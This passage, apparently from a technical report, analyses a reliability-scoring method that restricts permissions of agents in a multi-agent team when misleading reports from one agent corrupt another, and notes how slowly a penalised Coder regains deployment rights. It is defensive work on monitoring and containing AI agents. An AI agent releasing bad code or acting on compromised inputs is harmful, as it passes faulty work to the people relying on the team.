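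The method also needs checks that can detect when an agent is wrong, and it assigns all five of its scores to agents rather than to links. If Researcher's reports make Coder unreliable, Coder loses permissions. This still limits the damage, because a misled Coder can release bad code just as a compromised one can. But it doesn't correct Researcher, and Coder's permissions return slowly. At the simulation's rate of forgetting, an agent whose reliability score had settled at 0.13 would need about 110 steps of normal work to raise it to 0.55. Coder could therefore remain unable to send programs to Deployer long after the team had cut the link from Researcher to Coder, unless somebody reset Coder's record.
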